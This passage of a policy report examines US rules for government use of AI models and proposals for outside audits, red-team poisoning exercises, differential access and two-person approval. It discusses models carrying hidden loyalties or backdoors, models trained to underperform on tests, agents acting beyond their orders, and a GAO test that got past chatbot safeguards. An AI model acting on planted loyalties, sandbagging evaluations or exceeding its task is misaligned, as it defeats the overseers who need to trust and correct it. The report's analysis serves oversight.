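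The promise covers only the companies themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes the accord as voluntary.

The accord's outside auditor is an addition to the government's own instruments, none of which gives an independent party a similar role. An honest auditor might find a poisoned data set before the model reached an agency. But the accord covers only what happens at the developer, and an agency can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after delivery. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir, whose companies help put models on government networks, attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the Director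 of National Intelligence, to lead a task force on superintelligence. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety influenced that choice, since Clayton oversees the agency.

### How the instruments compare

The tables include NSPM-11, since it replaced the 2024 framework. They show the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | Who checks compliance | What happens on a breach |
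|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 framework | Almost certainly withdrawn | National security agencies | Each agency's own AI officials | No outside penalty |
| NSPM-11 | In force | National security agencies; suppliers through contracts | Agency heads, with some reports to the White House | Suppliers can lose contracts; no stated penalty for an agency |
| Pentagon AI strategy | In force | Pentagon staff; suppliers through contracts | Pentagon leaders | Internal discipline or contract remedies |
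| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Law | The Pentagon; contractors once it amends their terms | The Pentagon, which reports to Congress | Contract remedies; pressure from Congress |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill | Not yet final | Mainly the Pentagon | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| June 2026 executive order | In force | Federal agencies; developers only if they join | The agencies that run the scheme | No penalty for a developer that declines |
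| White House accord | Signed | Six companies | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |

| Instrument | Integrity | Access | Logging | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 framework | Realistic tests and monitoring | Trained operators, human oversight | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Extra checks on AI that labels a person an insider threat |
| NSPM-11 | No material change by outsiders without approval | Staff get the best models quickly; suppliers can't cut them off | Ability to monitor a system, with no standard for records | Offers companies help with vetting staff |
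| Pentagon AI strategy | Left to other rules | New models within 30 days; wide sharing of data | Left to other rules | Left to other rules |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Policies against tampering and poisoned data | Protection against theft and exposure | Auditing, monitoring and incident reports | Covers contractors' staff |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill | House: find and fix AI vulnerabilities | House: faster security approval | House: track AI incidents | No specific provision reported |
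| June 2026 executive order | Tests cyber ability, not tampering | Government access for up to 30 days | No specific rule | Insider-risk terms for the government's access |
| White House accord | Controls on ability and alignment | Controls against unintended hacking | Reports to the board | No specific promise |

### What the public texts leave out

The rules have weakened most for biological research. Until June 2026, a defence laboratory that relied on a model for sensitive work with dangerous pathogens had to treat this as a high-impact use, which required a risk assessment and human oversight. NSPM-11 has no such category, the executive order's assessments cover only cyber ability, and the July life-sciences policy mostly exempts work done entirely on a computer. The governance policy that was due in September might restore some of the old conditions.

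The public texts also don't require an agency to keep every question and answer, or to let someone outside its chain of command read them. Older rules already require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, as Pistillo and colleagues note, and this may capture an analyst's questions to a model. But officials wrote those rules with human users in mind, so the monitoring could easily miss what an AI agent does over 15 hours while its user is asleep.

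Even a complete log wouldn't always lead to a prosecution. The executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. It cites the main federal hacking law, but the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in 2021. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, and the court held that this was not hacking because he was entitled to use the database. An analyst is in much the same position when she asks an approved model for flaws she intends to sell. Prosecutors could still charge her with selling the secrets, as they did Peter Williams.

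The law also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, so if a senior official orders the misuse, the exemption depends on whether the order was lawful. Agency lawyers usually decide that in private.

### Rules the public cannot see

Unpublished rules may cover some of these gaps. For example, NSA analysts may work under detailed rules on logs and approvals. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days and allows the NSA to keep its testing methods secret. The benchmarks under the executive order are also classified.

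Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid the review. A published threshold might also show a foreign intelligence service which abilities worry the United States most. These reasons don't justify withholding how many models the government has reviewed or delayed, or whether a developer can appeal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

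*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had also criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while it worked on secret safety measures with the companies. The intelligence committees can ask to see classified rules, so they are better placed than the public to find out whether the measures fill the gaps. But a developer that has agreed to a secret review and an agency that wants the model both have reasons to tell the committees as little as possible.

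### The European Union's exclusion

European agencies have no common AI law for this work either. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the act's preamble states that international law is the better framework for military AI.

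The word "exclusively" keeps many systems inside the act. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army has to meet the act's requirements, although the army may use the system for its own purposes without following them. The act also covers police work and a health ministry's ordinary work on epidemics. It could cover a civilian institute's study of a virus for the health ministry but not the institute's study of the same virus for the defence ministry.

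The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the act separately imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A European intelligence agency that buys such a model therefore benefits somewhat from the act, even though the act doesn't govern how its analysts use the model. The American order offers no equivalent because its tests are optional.

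National law governs the rest and varies widely. In the Netherlands, an independent board normally has to approve the intelligence services' hacking operations in advance, whether a person or an AI agent does the work. All EU members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state that intercepts communications in bulk needs independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. These protections cover spying much better than laboratory science, so a defence ministry that uses a model to study pathogens may have no comparable outside supervisor.

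## Proposals for outside audits and tighter access

The Dutch intelligence services normally need an outside board's approval before hacking, but no published American rule gives an outsider similar power over how agencies use AI models. Some reformers want people outside the executive branch to examine the models, and others want to make it harder for one person acting alone to use a model for dangerous work.

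### The case for a congressional evaluator

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have its own team of model testers. It worries about a model with a secret loyalty to someone in the executive branch. Such a model might, for instance, overlook intelligence that incriminates that person. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only executive-branch bodies, such as the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, are now in a position to test government models for hidden loyalties.
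2. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but none to look for loyalty to the executive itself.
3. The executive has enough power over developers to get such a loyalty into a model, perhaps without having to ask.
4. Congress therefore needs an evaluator that the executive does not control, with legal authority to test government models and the commercial ones that most offices use.

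The evaluator could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who wrote the argument for the foundation, suggest in another version that Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice until Congress cut off the funding in 1995. They do not claim that any official has tried to plant a loyalty in a model, but they want the evaluator in place before any official tries.

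### Who can test the models now

GAO has already tested models without the executive branch's help. In spring 2026, without the developers' knowledge, its investigators asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO ran only one test per model and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the models, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported.

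Congress can therefore have a commercial model examined without anyone's permission. But GAO had only a customer's access, and in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, auditors with that level of access did not find the planted goal. GAO also could not have reached Claude Gov or a model on a classified network this way, so the foundation's claim largely holds for those models.

CAISI has much more experience. UPI (2026) reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But its work has become harder for outsiders to follow. That month, the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's newest testing agreements from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the National Cyber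 Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, but that claim comes from a small investment site and needs better confirmation.

Large agencies also have inspectors general, who can read classified records and report to Congress. An inspector general could start reading an agency's model logs immediately, and is better placed than GAO to catch an analyst who misuses a model. But the president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop certain inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress.

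The congressional intelligence committees are outside the executive branch, and the law requires agencies to keep them informed. They can ask for a test's results but have no laboratory to repeat the test in. Senator Warner, for example, could not check what he understood the NSA's director to have told him about Mythos.

Lawsuits can reveal technical facts, as Anthropic's did about Claude Gov. But a plaintiff has to show an injury, and a person harmed by a model's secret loyalty would probably never know. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by lawyers and journalists who suspected the NSA of intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it had.

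A whistleblower has a better chance of exposing a planted loyalty, because someone at the developer would have to know about it. Intelligence employees and contractors can take an urgent complaint to Congress through an inspector general. This route can fail too. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. If a developer's staff instead drifted towards pleasing the government through many small training decisions, employees would have no plot to report.

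### Whether the executive would look, and whether developers would resist

People in the executive have different interests, so some of them may look for models loyal to the executive, despite the claim that nobody there would. A new president would want to find a model loyal to his predecessor, so an official who planted one would have to worry about who wins the next election. This deterrent is much weaker if the model favours whoever holds the office, because each new president would benefit from leaving it in place.

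An evaluator could test for favouritism by giving a model pairs of reports that describe the same misconduct and differ only in who committed it. If an unbiased model flags 80 of 100 reports about unknown officials, it should flag about 80 when the reports name the president's allies, and would almost never flag as few as 60 by chance. CAISI could run this test as easily as Congress could, but someone would have to tell it to. The test would still miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

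Events in 2026 support the claim about power over developers. The foundation lists government contracts, export licences for chips, antitrust cases and security approvals as means of pressure. The government put this kind of pressure on Anthropic, but the company still refused the Pentagon's terms, so it does not always work. If a company gave in quietly, there would be no such public record.

The foundation's example is the Biden White House, which pressed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The majority noted that the companies had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement. The case shows that officials are tempted to apply such pressure, but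 it is weaker evidence that the pressure makes companies do things they would otherwise refuse to do.

Even if every step of that argument is right, an evaluator in Congress would have the same defect as one in the executive branch, because it would have little reason to look for a model that favours the majority party's leaders. The foundation concedes that the access that lets an evaluator check a model would also let it shape the model. With an evaluator in each branch, each would at least have reason to look for models that favour the other branch's leaders.

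### Independence, clearances, staff and weights

GAO works for Congress, but the president nominates its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term. President Trump has chosen Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. GAO has repeatedly found that office's spending freezes unlawful. A ten-member commission is supposed to recommend at least three candidates, but WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reported that the commission's usual lengthy review did not take place. A Senate committee approved Ueland by eight votes to seven on 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

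An evaluator meant to detect models loyal to the White House would look less credible under Ueland, who came straight from there. He may still prove independent, since he promises to be nonpartisan and only Congress can remove a comptroller general. The full Senate has yet to vote on his nomination.

Agencies can also decline to help. Senator Gary Peters accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits, and FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* calls this a common tactic across the administration. GAO can sue for records, except those about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. GAO would therefore need the NSA's voluntary cooperation unless Congress changed the law.

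Clearances are a smaller obstacle, since GAO already has staff who review secret weapons programmes. In 2008 David Walker, then its head, told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but did not use it, because Congress was not asking for any audits there.

Specialists would be harder to get. GAO has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, but its usual work is closer to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its audit of how agencies buy AI, than to searching model weights for a backdoor. A spending bill would raise its budget by nearly 6 per cent (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*), or about $50 million. If GAO spent $10 million of that on model testing, it could employ 25 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads. That is enough for a useful team, though AI companies pay their best researchers several times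 $400,000.

The team could bring its tools to the developer's premises or the agency's closed network, so it would not need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target. It should examine the copy that analysts use, because the agency may have retrained it. It would also want the training data, which the developer holds. GAO has rights to agencies' records and to some of their contractors' records, but these rights probably do not cover weights and training data, so Congress would have to grant that access expressly.

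GAO also could not order an agency to stop using a model. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general may not carry out the laws, because Congress can remove him. GAO could report what it found, and Congress would then have to legislate, withhold money or put public pressure on the agency.

Congress could instead leave the work to private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most capable models to undergo review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports compulsory audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Private firms can hire more easily than GAO, but like the auditor in the White House accord, they would probably check only the developer.

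In the meantime, the foundation wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models. It thinks developers might welcome this, because if an official demanded that they plant a loyalty in a model, they could reply that auditors would detect it. Current tests miss too much for that to be true, although the official might accept the claim without checking.

### Four recommendations on model integrity

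Banerjee and Aarne, whose report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supplied much of the foundation's technical case, make four recommendations of their own. All four mainly address tampering, though some would help with other failures. It is not publicly clear how far the government has carried out any of them.

| Recommendation | Failures it addresses | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led red teams attack developers | Tampering; break-ins and theft | The June 2026 memorandum plans joint exercises |
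| Voluntary security standards from NIST, the federal standards institute | Tampering; theft; insiders at developers | The defence act requires a framework for Pentagon contractors |
| A centre for sharing information about attacks | Tampering; break-ins | The 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre with a narrower purpose |
| Three new research programmes | Tampering; theft; models that act beyond their orders | TrojAI, an existing intelligence research programme on backdoors |

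Under the red-team proposal, intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while private security firms would start with some access and try to poison a model. The work is split because few people are good at both. The firms would work on a replica, since poisoning a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions. One or two developers would volunteer at first. By the third year, the government could make the exercises compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

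Banerjee and Aarne want people to attack an AI model and its makers in an exercise based on Eligible Receiver. In that 1997 exercise, an NSA team used publicly available tools in simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and its success helped bring about what became Cyber Command. AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes a different kind of test, in which Mythos was the tool used to test classified systems. Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to test poisoning through the public web, because the planted behaviour has to survive all the later training.

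The standards would extend the top three of RAND's security levels to cover tampering as well as theft. At the lowest of the three, a developer should be able to withstand an attack by about ten professionals with $1 million. At the next level, the attackers would be about 100 people with a year and $10 million, and at the highest, 1,000 people with several years and nearly $1 billion. Companies could ignore a voluntary standard, but an agency could refuse to buy from those that did.

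The sharing centre would let developers, cloud companies and agencies such as the NSA and FBI warn each other about attacks. Developers hesitate to share this information partly because competition law might treat it as collusion, so Banerjee and Aarne want an explicit exemption for reports of poisoning. The Action Plan's version is for infrastructure companies that use AI and leaves out the developers.

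The research programmes would study how to find planted behaviour, secure training systems, and get useful work from a model that nobody fully trusts. The third area is the most relevant to agents like those in AISI's July tests, because a monitor that blocks an attack on an outsider is useful whether the agent was poisoned or pursued its task too aggressively.

Executive agencies would lead or take part in nearly all of the recommended measures, so the measures would help a good deal against a foreign intelligence service but do very little to prevent a loyalty that the executive itself wanted in a model.

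### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders stronger capabilities than the public gets. Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos was one example, and OpenAI's for GPT-Rosalind is another. Withholding a dangerous capability from everyone leaves defenders unprepared when an attacker steals it or builds something similar. A developer can restrict access more or less tightly, depending mainly on how much harm the model could do.

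| Option | Who decides | How users are verified | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access, for modest abilities | The developer | Little or no checking | The developer closes the account; it cannot recall published weights |
| Managed access, for abilities that many defenders need but attackers could misuse | The developer, or an independent body that accredits users | Identity, employer and stated purpose; secure login | On a fixed date, when the project finishes, or after misuse |
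| Denial by default, for abilities close to those of a leading state | The developer or a government, case by case | Checks on each person; sometimes supervised terminals | At once, by closing the terminal or account |

An independent accrediting body makes sense when applicants compete with the developer, because the developer might otherwise find reasons to refuse them. The body could also check individual government users. Their own agencies usually choose those users now.

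Under the strictest option, the operator would run the model itself and give others only the results. A water company, for example, would receive a list of flaws in its software without using the model. This would keep the number of users very low, but the operator would learn every client's weaknesses. If the operator were the NSA, clients would reasonably wonder whether it had told them about every flaw it found.

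A developer can also limit what the model can do. If an agency only needs help with software, the developer could train a smaller model on the larger one's answers about code, or try to remove knowledge of biology from a copy of the larger model. Researchers still have to show that such methods remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the model good at its job. Filters are easier to add, but people keep finding ways past them.

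Access should lapse unless somebody renews it. For example, an analyst approved to find flaws in one program would lose access to the stronger model once the program's developer had fixed them.

Differential access favours large organisations. Hospitals, schools and small water utilities are frequent targets, but few have the staff to pass the checks or use the model well. They would benefit mainly if their software suppliers had access. The approach also depends on choosing trustworthy users, so it offers little protection when one of them turns dishonest or receives an improper order.

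### Approval by two people

An agency could apply the two-person rule to the most dangerous requests, such as a question about how a pathogen might overcome a vaccine. The system would keep the relevant capability locked until both people had approved the request.

If each approver has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt and the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent (1 in 10,000). Now suppose both approve whatever their shared superior orders, and he also has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. An improper request gets through if he is corrupt, or if he is honest but both approvers are corrupt. The probability of this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01², or about 1.01 per cent.

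| Who has to approve | Chance that an improper request gets through |
|---|---|
| Two independent people | 0.01 per cent |
| Two people who obey the same superior | 1.01 per cent |
| Three people who obey the same superior | 1.00 per cent |
| One person who obeys the superior and one who does not | 0.02 per cent |

Moving one approver outside the chain of command makes the arrangement about fifty times safer, while adding a third subordinate barely helps. The 1 per cent figure is hypothetical, and real subordinates sometimes refuse, but the comparison shows why an agency that already has a two-person rule may still need an outsider.

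The outsider also has to understand the request. If an honest outsider fails to recognise half of the improper requests, the chance of an improper request getting through rises from 0.02 per cent back to about 1 per cent. A judge with no training in virology might approve nearly anything a confident scientist requested, so she would need a technical adviser who does not work for the agency.

How independent the approver must be depends on who might give the improper order. A laboratory director could not easily pressure an official from another agency, but the president could. GAO probably could not approve operations, since that is executive work. A court is a more natural choice, and the United States already has one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret. But that court repeatedly authorised the NSA's unlawful bulk collection of phone records after hearing only the government's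 side, so an approver for AI work would do better with somebody appointed to argue against each request.

### Delay, wider secrecy and rivals

An outside audit could avoid delaying deployment by taking place while analysts are already using the model, but a backdoor could then operate for weeks before anyone found it. Auditing the model before deployment would be safer but would conflict with the Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days. One compromise is to allow a new version for ordinary work immediately but bar it from weapons research until the audit is finished.

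Red-team exercises and tighter standards would slow the developers more than the agencies. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Under differential access, defenders with pending applications do most of the waiting. An outside approver would delay each sensitive request. If an agency sent 20 requests a day and each took half an hour to review, the reviewer would need ten hours, so the agency would have to approve whole projects instead of individual requests or hire more reviewers.

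Each proposal would also give more people access to secrets. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties can use invented test cases instead of analysts' questions, but an outside approver has to see the most sensitive questions. A sharing centre would hold descriptions of successful attacks on several developers, and a thief could use a red team's report to decide where to begin. These risks are reasons to keep the groups small and separate, but they are a poor argument for excluding outsiders entirely, because an agency could make the same objection to any oversight.

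A rival state does not have to accept any of these limits. This matters most for differential access, because once a foreign developer publishes a model of similar ability, restricting access becomes pointless and hinders only defenders. It matters much less for security standards, because a rival that skips them gets models that are easier to poison. Audits and approvals also protect a state from its own insiders, which is useful whatever its rivals do.

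The argument about rivals is strong during a cyberattack, when a hospital could lose its records while waiting a day for approval. Surveillance law already allows for emergencies by letting the Attorney General authorise an interception and apply to the court within seven days. An agency could likewise use a model to defend a network first and seek approval afterwards. It should not do so for questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, because nobody can take the answer back if the approver later refuses. That research usually takes months, so a few days' wait would give a rival very little advantage.
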